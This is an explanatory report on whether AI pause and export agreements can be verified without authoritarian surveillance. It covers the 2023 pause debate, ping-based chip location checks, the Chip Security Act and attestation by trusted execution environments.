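# Privacy-Preserving Verification of AI Agreements as an Answer to the Charge of Authoritarian Enforcement

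## The charge that enforcing an AI pause needs a police state

An AI pause is a halt, or a ceiling, on the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. One government might order it at home, or many might agree on it by treaty. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Much of the dispute since then has been about enforcement. A rule that nobody can check depends on goodwill, and a country that suspects its rivals of cheating has reason to cheat as well. Critics say that checking compliance across the world would take intrusive surveillance and a dangerous concentration of state power, perhaps a police state. This report calls that claim the authoritarian-enforcement objection. Verification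 researchers have answered with designs that would let a company or a country show that it is keeping an agreement while revealing very little else.

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so they are usually its owner's most valuable secret. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Large-scale training and inference both require AI chips, which are specialized data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state an amount of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. An H100 can perform at most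 about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a plausible rate in practice, a thousand H100s take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP.

### The 2023 pause debate

In September 2023 the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, hosted a debate on whether to push for a pause. The essays in its *AI Pause Debate (2023)* range from a plea for a worldwide stop to arguments against any pause. Almost no one taking part thought AI was harmless. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary published the following month on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander described participants who believed AI might destroy the world but disagreed about whether a pause would help.

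They roughly agreed on what a working pause would look like. Governments would ban new models above some size, for example those that took more computation to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to sell those chips to countries that stayed out. This outline doesn't require governments to watch private citizens, but the objection is that they would eventually have to.

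Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gave the fullest argument for this charge. It concerned legal restrictions, with no fixed end, that delay advanced AI for more than ten years beyond the date at which it would otherwise spread. By advanced AI Barnett meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work, and he put the chance of such restrictions at between 10 and 50 percent. He was quite uncertain about a short pause, but warned that short pauses tend to grow longer. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, for example, was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. And if a pause could be lifted only once a new system was proven safe, he doubted that anyone could prove it within decades.

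His argument begins with the incentive to defect. He thought a country that broke ranks and built advanced AI could become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Nearly all governments would gain from a common minimum tax on capital, yet they fail to stop tax havens because a country that undercuts the others profits. The gain from defecting on AI would be far larger. So a long pause would need very strong global coordination, probably a world government, and bringing in unwilling countries might mean war.

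The analogy is weak in one respect. A tax haven needs only a statute, while a country that wants to train a large model needs chips, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the supply chain for those chips is narrow and lends itself to monitoring. Barnett's next argument is that this obstacle may not last. Starting from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, he reasoned that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level system with only about 10^24 FLOP, which cost on the order of $1 million in 2023. (The thousand H100s above would cost about $1.4 million to rent at $2 an hour each.) That figure covers only the computation. Nobody in 2023 knew how to turn that computation into a human-level system at any price, and Barnett claims only that the brain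 shows it can be done. He added that once somebody had done it, others could copy the result cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices.

The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even a worldwide ban that raised the cost of producing hardware by 1000 percent might cause only a decade of delay. Such a rise would make hardware eleven times as expensive, which three and a half halvings would undo in seven to ten years.

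Algorithms improve too. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends held, the cost of a given result would halve about every seven months, and a $1 million run would cost less than $10 after ten years. Barnett does not extend the calculation that far, and the result is unreliable because the nine-month figure is very uncertain and comes from one branch of AI. It does show why he thought controlling hardware would not be enough.

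The most troubling part of his case concerns algorithmic progress. Better chips come from a few enormous factories, but better algorithms come mostly from small-scale work, such as laboratory experiments and ideas that researchers post online. He wrote that stopping this work would require an unprecedented monitoring apparatus and a police force that suppresses "what is ordinarily considered free speech." He concluded that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades. He called this conclusion uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate, and he said that advocates of a pause were not asking for a police state.

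To show what a police state might look like, Barnett borrowed a scene from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has asked what it would take to keep cheap and catastrophic technologies from spreading. In the scene, every citizen wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to the cloud. Software interprets the stream, and when it flags something suspicious, an officer looks in and may send the police. Barnett feared that the damage would outlast the pause, as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany. He granted that even a global police state could be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing that.

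### Tyranny, and the first replies

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the same debate that a pause would mostly backfire. Astral Codex Ten quotes several effects she predicted, including that illegal labs would rent computing power in countries outside the pause and that enforcement would get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. Readers took her to mean only that a pause would not work. She later added a note explaining that she had two objections, each sufficient on its own. She thinks it unlikely that anyone can establish a global pause that achieves what its advocates want. Even if someone could, she would oppose it, because the global bodies needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in its own right.

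She refers to Barnett for the details of that second objection, but her emphasis is different. Barnett argues that enforcement leads to a police state because the authorities must watch more people as training gets cheaper. Her worry would apply even if inspectors only ever visited a few hundred data centers, since an institution strong enough to coerce the great powers over AI could also coerce them over other things.

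David Manheim, who favored a pause under a regulatory agency, replied to Belrose that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none has led to global tyranny. That is a fair account of past treaties, but none of them had to suppress something as profitable as Barnett expects AI to be.

In another early reply, a commenter on Barnett's essay accepted for the sake of argument that an indefinite pause would require totalitarianism, but denied that this made totalitarianism much more likely. The commenter wrote that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first, and that it was hard to imagine the West consenting to surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes. Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship "silly." He wrote that global treaties fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and that voters who dislike AI enough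 to support a ban would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. Barnett answered the commenter that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century, and that governments have been growing for two hundred years.

The reply seems right, at least for democracies. But if states would sooner drop a pause than police it, a pause that needs policing will not last. Barnett allowed for this when he said that one could read his argument about coordination either as a case against the feasibility of a long pause or as an account of its drawbacks. The reply also covers only the extreme case. A government could stop well short of neck-worn cameras and still search homes, license computers or read researchers' mail. There is some reason to doubt, though, that long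 prohibitions need great brutality at all. Alexander observed that California has all but banned building houses, which people a hundred years ago would have thought impossible without a hypercompetent police state.

### Four claims inside one objection

People who raise the authoritarian-enforcement objection often run together several claims, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

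1. The surveillance claim: the authorities would have to watch ordinary people, including what they do on their own computers and what research they share.
2. The secrets claim: companies and states would have to expose their secrets to inspectors, and through them perhaps to rivals.
3. The abuse claim: whoever holds the powers of enforcement could turn them to other ends.
4. The spread claim: monitoring that starts with a few large data centers would have to reach smaller and smaller machines as training gets cheaper.

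Barnett rests his case on the spread claim and derives the surveillance claim from it. Enforcers have little reason to look into anyone's home at today's scale of training, but they would if a run cost $10. His point about algorithms is a separate argument for the same conclusion, because it concerns what people may publish, which would matter even if chips stayed expensive. Belrose's later note is a version of the abuse claim.

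Neither of them develops the secrets claim, which comes from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, notes that states have long refused inspection methods that leak information of military value and, to a lesser extent, those that leak trade secrets. Engineers have done most of their work on this claim, and this has caused some confusion about what they have answered.

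### Two things that go by the name of privacy

The word "privacy" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. Cryptographers who call a verification method privacy-preserving usually mean that it protects a company's weights, code or training data, while critics of a pause are concerned with ordinary people's freedom from being watched. It is clearer to call the first "confidentiality" and keep "privacy" for the second.

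Baker and colleagues come close to drawing this line. They use "confidentiality-preserving" for protecting corporate intellectual property and state secrets, and "privacy-preserving" for protecting individuals whose sensitive data is in AI datasets. Even the second term is narrower than Barnett's concern, because it covers a person who doesn't want the verifier to read their medical record in a training set, but not a person in Bostrom's world, who wants no verifier at all.

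A verification scheme can keep data confidential without limiting who is monitored, and vice versa. Suppose a law required every laptop to send the authorities an hourly encrypted proof that it was not training a forbidden model, and the proof disclosed nothing else. The data would stay confidential, but the state would still have a monitor in every home with a laptop. If inspectors could instead read every line of code at the five largest AI companies, those companies could not keep their code secret, but hardly anyone else would be affected.

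The limited scope of the monitoring is the main protection for ordinary people. Baker and colleagues would monitor only large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. They remark that this limit could be seen as a feature because it leaves less room for government overreach. They exclude anything smaller partly because monitoring it would mean intruding on smaller computing clusters and even consumer hardware.

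But the limit that protects privacy also lets smaller training runs escape verification. Barnett's 10^24 FLOP run, which would take a thousand H100s a month, already falls below it. Baker and colleagues agree that it is probably not viable to prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed amount of computation or level of capability, since chips keep getting better and more numerous and algorithms more efficient. Unlike Barnett, they conclude that verification should oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. They describe slowing the trend itself, through rules on hardware manufacturing and perhaps on expensive experiments with algorithms, as a costly way to gain time. This is a coherent answer to the claim about spread, but it amounts to giving up on a permanent ban.

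### The reply from verification

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple give the general reply to this charge in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They argue that governments trying to prevent the misuse of AI have to choose between no oversight and intrusive oversight only because current technology offers no trustworthy way to prove anything about an AI system without handing it over. A developer who wants to show that a model passed a safety test must either ask for trust or submit the model, its most valuable property, to an outside auditor. Ammann and Dalrymple compare this to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers had to take the seller's word for a car's mileage.

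Their odometer would be a separate processor added to the AI chip, inside a casing that detects tampering. It would observe and certify how the owner uses the chip. They argue that it would let an owner prove how much computation was used to train a model, roughly where a chip is, or that a model passed a given evaluation, "without resorting to intrusive government oversight and surveillance." Weights and training data would stay with the owner, because the checks would run locally and only the results would be shared.

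If it worked, this would be a strong answer to the secrets claim. It bears less directly on the surveillance claim, by making it possible to police AI through data-center hardware instead of people. The essay gives support to both sides of the abuse claim, because the processor could certify compliance but could also optionally enforce rules, which somebody would have to choose. Ammann and Dalrymple mainly wanted to let AI spread widely and safely, and to let chips be sold abroad without losing control over their use, and they were not writing with a pause in mind. They proposed a research program of about three years and $30 million to build a mature prototype that industry could develop further. Methods that need no new hardware exist in principle, but IFP's essay calls the cryptographic ones "egregiously expensive" for AI.

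### The vocabulary of checking

The prover is the party that wants to show it complies, either a company or a state. The verifier is the party that checks, which might be a government agency or an international body. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the prover first declares what large computing clusters it owns and what it has used them for. The verifier must then establish that the prover used the declared compute as it says and within the rules, and that there is no undeclared compute, meaning hidden chips or hidden work on known ones. A prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these two checks is weaker.

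Much of the checking relies on commitments. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a piece of data now so that the prover can answer for it later. The prover takes a file x, say a snapshot of a model's weights in the middle of training, adds a random number r, and runs both through a public function H. Only the result goes to the verifier:

c = H(x, r)

This c may be just 256 bits long. In practice, nobody can work backward from it to the weights, and the prover cannot find another file that gives the same c. If a question comes up a year later, the prover can enter x and r into a machine that both sides trust, which computes H again. A match shows that the prover has not swapped the file, but not that the original file was genuine. To check that, the verifier may use recomputation, rerunning part of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

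Three other tools come up repeatedly. Attestation is a statement about a chip's state, such as which software it has loaded, that the chip signs with a built-in key so that a distant party can check the signature. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides data even from the machine's operator and can attest to the software inside. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

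These tools are at very different stages of development. Each can be graded as a design on paper, a laboratory demonstration that shows the principle on a small scale, a working prototype that has been built and run under realistic conditions, or a product in commercial use. The grade depends on the purpose as well as the device. Chip makers already sell trusted execution environments to protect customers' data, but the same feature might not hold up against a state that owns the chips, keeps them in its own building and is determined to deceive. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies they survey still need to be built or subjected to serious attempts to break them.

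Scher and Thiergart likewise judge that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research before they can be used. They remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors can count chips and install cameras where the chips cannot yet provide reliable evidence about themselves. Relying on immature tools therefore requires more inspectors inside data centers, which reduces confidentiality for companies and states but has very little effect on the general public as long as training happens in data centers.

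## Verifying where chips are

Any agreement that limits large-scale computing depends on a list of AI chips and the buildings that house them. The list goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip, and location verification is a way to keep checking remotely where the chips are. Nearly all the practical work on it has come from export control. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), tens of thousands are smuggled there each year.

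Satellite navigation of the kind found in phones is a weak way to locate smuggled chips, because their owners, unlike most phone owners, want the reported location to be wrong and can feed the receiver false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, required that the method hold up against people with a strong motive to falsify a chip's position. The leading candidate measures how long the chip takes to answer a message.

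### How a ping sets a maximum distance

Ping-based location verification, also called delay-based, works in four steps.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and keeps a register of the matching public keys.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature.
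4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the register.

Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot record an old answer and play it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the elapsed time t limits how far away it can be:

d = v × t / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal, and dividing by two allows for the trip there and back. Suppose the answer arrives after 8 milliseconds. At 300,000 km per second, light travels 2,400 km in that time, so the chip must be within 1,200 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200,000 km per second, which lowers the limit to 800 km. The 800 km limit is safe only if the owner has no faster link. Chains of microwave towers and some satellite links carry signals at close to the speed of light, so a verifier facing a rich opponent should use 1,200 km.

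The chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables do not run straight, routers take time to forward messages and the chip takes time to sign. Each millisecond of this delay adds 150 km to the limit at the speed of light, or 100 km at fibre speed.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, an export-control researcher at IAPS, gave the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark server is in neighboring Singapore and a smuggler has sent the chip on to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, the challenge and the signature need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip, even at the speed of light. The smuggler therefore cannot produce the 8-millisecond answer that a chip in Malaysia could give.

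The owner can easily delay the chip's answer, but this only enlarges the circle the server calculates, and the chip's true position is still inside it. Delay can therefore make a chip in Malaysia look as though it might be in China, but it can't do what a smuggler needs, which is to make a chip in China look as though it must be in Malaysia. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that people can route pings through proxy networks with relative ease. That is true, but a proxy in Malaysia that forwards the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen only adds delay. To make the chip appear to be in Malaysia, the proxy would have to sign the challenge itself, which requires the chip's key.

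A single server can only place a chip within a large area. A circle with a 1,200 km radius around Singapore includes Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City. If a second server in Bangkok also gets an answer within 8 milliseconds, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, which excludes Jakarta. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports legislation on the subject, describes systems with a dozen or more servers around the world.

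*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes converting each delay into an estimate of the actual distance and triangulating a position from several estimates. This gives a smaller region but is somewhat less secure, because an owner can shift the estimated position by adding different delays for different servers. When delays are used only to set maximum distances, adding to them can only enlarge the overlap.

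### What the check reveals and what it misses

A successful ping shows the verifier which chip responded, that it was running at that moment, and roughly where it was. It reveals nothing about the model, the data or the work. The verifier would also learn, over many thousands of pings, how many chips operate in a region and when they go offline. A company might want to keep that information private, and a defense ministry certainly would. Hoefer warns that a tracking system could end up broadcasting sensitive locations. Still, pings disclose much less than an inspector's visit. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate delay-based checks "not invasive" and on-site inspections "invasive", and give both their highest grade for effectiveness.

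*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more private version, in which the device itself contacts the landmark, perhaps without giving its identity, and times the reply. The device could then issue a signed statement that it is in an allowed area, without disclosing its position. This requires a secure processor beside the chip, like the odometer that Ammann and Dalrymple proposed, because the verifier has to trust the device's own measurement.

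How much this matters to ordinary people depends on which chips are on the register. The method works equally well on any networked chip with a key in it, and US export controls have at times covered Nvidia's fastest gaming card, so a register based only on computing speed could include chips in private computers within a few years.

The check cannot locate a chip that has no power or that its owner has disconnected from the network. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method also gives limited visibility while chips are being shipped or stored in warehouses. If an agreement covers 100,000 chips and 2 percent of them are off or broken on an average day, 2,000 chips will not respond, twice as many as it takes to perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. The verifier can limit how long any single chip may go without responding. If each chip had to respond from its proper region once a week, the owner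 of a hidden cluster would have to keep sending its chips back. Somebody must still investigate the chips that miss the deadline, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem. With a copy of the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the response time would make the chip appear to be in Malaysia. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that anyone with physical access to a chip, including its owner, can potentially extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint, a set of measurable quirks in its silicon, instead of by a stored secret. In small-scale laboratory tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. This is encouraging, but recognizing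 a few chips is much easier than telling apart hundreds of thousands of the same model when some owners are trying to make their chips pass for others.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who benefits from its computing. Hoefer gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a chip that it can rent over the internet, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such renting supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing. All of those rented chips could pass a location check. Chips that never entered the register wouldn't be checked at all, because no server would be set up to ping them.

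### Satellite signals that only come in

Some data centers, especially military ones, are deliberately kept off the internet. One solution is to send the challenge and the answer by satellite. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that owners would probably have to set up antennas, and whoever ran the scheme would have to pay for access to the satellites. But the chip would still transmit to the outside, and a military operator might refuse that too.

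A receive-only check sends nothing out of the building. An antenna on the roof picks up navigation signals and feeds them to a secure processor next to the chips, which calculates the position and keeps a signed record. The signals have to carry a cryptographic authentication code, as those from Europe's Galileo satellites already do, so that the owner cannot simply invent them.

The weak point of satellite positioning is the cable between the antenna and the chip. An owner could leave the antenna in Malaysia and forward its genuine signals over a network to Shenzhen, where the processor would calculate the antenna's position instead of its own. Forwarding takes at least 9 milliseconds over that distance, but it delays the signals from all the satellites equally, and an ordinary receiver treats a shared delay as an error in its own clock and corrects for it. To detect the delay, the processor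 needs an independent clock that the owner cannot adjust. A clock that drifts by one part in a million is wrong by 9 milliseconds after two and a half hours, so the clock would have to be considerably more accurate than that, or someone would have to reset it securely and often.

If the chip only receives signals and transmits nothing, the verifier learns nothing until an inspector collects the record, unless the chip is built to stop working outside its permitted area, which raises much larger questions of control. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that almost every method of built-in positioning needs some radio or network technology, and therefore extra components the chip might not otherwise have. For AI chips, the receive-only check is only a proposed design.

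### What has been built

Pings are further along. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Google already tracks, for security, the location of its own AI chips and of others in its data centers. This is ordinary commercial use, but Google is checking itself and has no reason to cheat. Transformer reports that developers have also demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, using the chip's existing ability to attest to its identity.

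Nvidia has built its own software for locating chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an update, demonstrated privately but not yet released at the time, that estimates a chip's position from its communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. The software uses the confidential-computing functions in the company's recent processors and would come first to the Blackwell generation, then possibly to older models. Nvidia presented it as a way for data-center operators to monitor the health and inventory of their own fleets. Installation is optional, so an operator who wants to hide chips can decline it.

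The best-known comparison of methods comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found that pings and physical inspections are the best ways to verify the location of AI chips, and that pings are more cost-effective. They propose combining pings with a small number of inspections, much as Avellar and Grunewald do. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum covered the subject in November 2026. Drawing on that article, El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compared the idea to Apple's Find My function, although people who use Find My want their phone to be found.

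Pings for tracking exported chips now exist as a working prototype. Avellar and Grunewald think they could be in place in about a year, though they label them "novel" because nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years and expected relatively low precision. They also doubted the security of current chips. The H100 appears to have a safeguard against reinstalling old versions of its firmware (its built-in control software), which may contain known flaws. But Scher and Thiergart thought the current safeguard was probably too weak and that new chips could be needed. Forgery is slow and expensive if extracting a key means dismantling a chip in a laboratory, but a flaw that exposed keys through software could work on every chip of the same model.

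### From the AI Action Plan to the Chip Security Act

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification for advanced AI chips, to keep them out of hostile countries. The following month, Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior official on discussions about possible software or physical changes to the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, had already required applicants for one type of foreign data center authorization to be able to show that chips had stayed in the intended country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* reports that BIS named delay-based verification as one way to do so.

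Congress had started slightly earlier, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025. A bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. Successive versions differ in how strictly they require location-verification technology. A July 2025 text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed pings through a trusted landmark server alongside periodic audits and certifications by American companies. An August version, also posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), called for a mechanism that permits location verification, using whatever technology would be feasible when the law took effect.

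ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. The vote came shortly after prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, says the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea stresses that the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology or remote shutdown, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

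*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The department would choose from about four kinds of mechanism, and pings are only one of them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, complains that the bill's audits are merely "periodic", so owners might have time to move equipment before inspectors arrive. That criticism is fair, and it also favors pings, because a server can send them without warning.

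The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the mandates in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately assured him that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's account is weak evidence because he supports the bill and is recalling private conversations, but it fits the software Nvidia had already demonstrated.

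By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defense bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, had signed off. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Even if the bill passed, the Commerce Department might choose audits and paperwork over pings.

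### From smugglers to states

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export control is a good place to test methods for later international agreements. It would give engineers experience with false alarms, broken chips and landmark servers. But a treaty would require more of the method in several respects.

Verifying a treaty can require more precise locations than enforcing export controls. An export officer needs to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, and locating it to a region several hundred kilometers across is often enough. If China belonged to a treaty, it could legitimately have chips in China, and the verifier would need to know whether they were in the declared data center or a secret one across the province. To place a chip within 10 km, a server must receive the chip's answer less than 0.07 milliseconds after sending a request, assuming signals travel at the speed of light.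 A server inside or beside the data center would be close enough, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a nearby landmark server can be very precise. But the chip would have to sign its answer extremely quickly, or the protocol would have to move signing out of the timed exchange. Each declared site would also need its own server, so a few machines scattered around the world would no longer be enough.

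Getting both sides to trust the system is harder still. Nvidia made the chips and runs the servers that its software uses, which suits Washington. Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors and would hardly accept American servers checking its compliance. Each side would need landmark servers that the other could not tamper with, because a state that controlled a server could make it report a falsely short delay. Both would also have to trust the register of keys and whoever put the keys into the chips. The United States would have to let others ping its data centers, and Chinese chip makers would need to build compatible keys into their chips.

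A smuggler may have dummy servers and forged papers, while a state has laboratories, years of time and thousands of chips to practice on. Success against smugglers would show that the protocol runs reliably on a large scale, but it would be much weaker evidence that a determined government could not extract the keys. Until independent teams have attacked the chips with resources comparable to a state's, location checks between rival states remain an unproven design.

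## Chips that report what software they run

A data center that passes every location check could be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Attestation is one way to tell remotely which it is doing. The chip signs a statement about its software, using the same kind of built-in key it uses to answer a location ping. Attestation is usually part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), which hides the data being processed, so an outsider could identify the program without seeing that data.

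Cloud computing created much of the demand for TEEs, because customers who rent computers want to be sure that the cloud company's staff cannot read their data or alter their software. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones can run ordinary applications because they protect a whole virtual machine (software that behaves like a complete computer).

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) asked whether AI agreements could rely on the same equipment. She wrote the essay as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty limiting AI training. She shares much of the critics' concern, and counts the loss of personal privacy for the sake of AI governance, or under its guise, among the worst ways it could fail. But she thinks the conflict between privacy and verification is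 partly false, because a verifier can check how a system handles data without seeing the data.

### From a secret key to a signed report

Leaving out some intermediate keys, attestation works as follows.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it loads its software in stages: first the firmware, then the operating system, then the application. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each stage and adds it to a running record called the measurement.
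3. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip puts that number, the measurement and the version of its firmware into a report, and signs the report with a key that the fused key vouches for.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer's own root certificate, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The measurement is hard to fake because each step builds on the one before. If m is the record so far and h is the hash of the next piece of software, the hardware replaces m with

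m' = H(m, h)

where H is a public hash function. Starting from zero, and writing f, s and a for the hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the application, the final value is

H(H(H(0, f), s), a)

A verifier with copies of the three approved files can compute this number in advance. Changing one character of the firmware changes f and everything after it. Software that loads later can add to the record, but it can't erase earlier entries or find an addition that restores the expected number. As with pings, the fresh random number stops the operator from replaying an old report.

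Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory, so the main processor's report does not cover them. Nvidia's H100 therefore has its own identity and produces its own report, and the two processors encrypt the data that passes between them. In one arrangement Intel offers, its service checks the main processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to an Nvidia service, so each manufacturer vouches for its own product.

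### Checking the program without reading the prompts

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists some claims that a treaty partner might want to check. One is that a cluster is doing only inference and no training. Another is that it is serving one particular model, which has already passed certain safety tests. (Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment.)

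To support the first claim, the measured program would need to contain code for answering prompts but none for adjusting weights, and have no way to load more code later. To support the second, the program could hash the model's weights as it loads them and add the hash to the report. The verifier would compare that hash with the one recorded when the model passed its tests. The verifier would receive a few hashes, some version numbers and a signature, while the prompts, answers and weights stayed in protected memory. The model's owner could also keep the weights from the data center's operator by releasing the decryption key only after the server had attested.

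The code is harder to keep secret. A hash is useful only to someone who knows which program it identifies, so the verifier or an auditor it trusts has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. Gloria Z is unsure whether an auditor could learn enough if a company concealed its model's architecture and other proprietary parts. Attestation therefore answers the secrets claim well for weights and customer data, but less well for a company's software.

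The approved program could also enforce rules on its users without reporting what they write. Gloria Z describes a service that passes every prompt through a safety filter inside the protected area and sends flagged material to a second private system, which decides what to do about it. A separate identity checker could issue a zero-knowledge proof that a user is old enough, so nobody needs to connect a name with a conversation. An auditor would check that the program includes these steps without seeing the prompts.

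She points out that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government is not using AI for surveillance. Suppose a state requires every large AI service to run a filter for weapons research, and people suspect that the filter also copies conversations to the police. A civil-liberties group could read the published code, confirm that it contains no such copying, and ask the servers to attest that they are running it. Each user's phone could also make this check before sending anything, then encrypt the message so that only the attested server can read it.

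That answers part of the surveillance claim, but attestation shows only what a program does. It doesn't prevent a government from demanding a worse program, such as one that forwards every conversation to the police, which can be attested just as reliably as one that forwards none. Commenters on *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* at the discussion site LessWrong raised this worry. One wrote that privacy-preserving monitoring is not far from the kind that destroys privacy, and that agencies eager to spy on everyone would take advantage. Another had watched companies use TEEs for decades to enforce copy protection against the machines' owners, and thought nothing good could be built on them.

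Critics are right that the same hardware can certify compliance with any rule. Public code offers some protection because a government would have to change the rule openly, or at least in a way that outside experts could find. It would not help people whose government doesn't mind if the change is noticed.

### Private AI services already in use

Companies have adopted attestation mainly to convince customers that nobody at the company can read their data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes a service for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it, and Apple cannot remove an entry from that log unnoticed. The machines that route the request cannot decrypt it. Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it. Outside researchers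 might therefore find a harmful change only after it had been running for weeks, but Apple could not later deny having made it.

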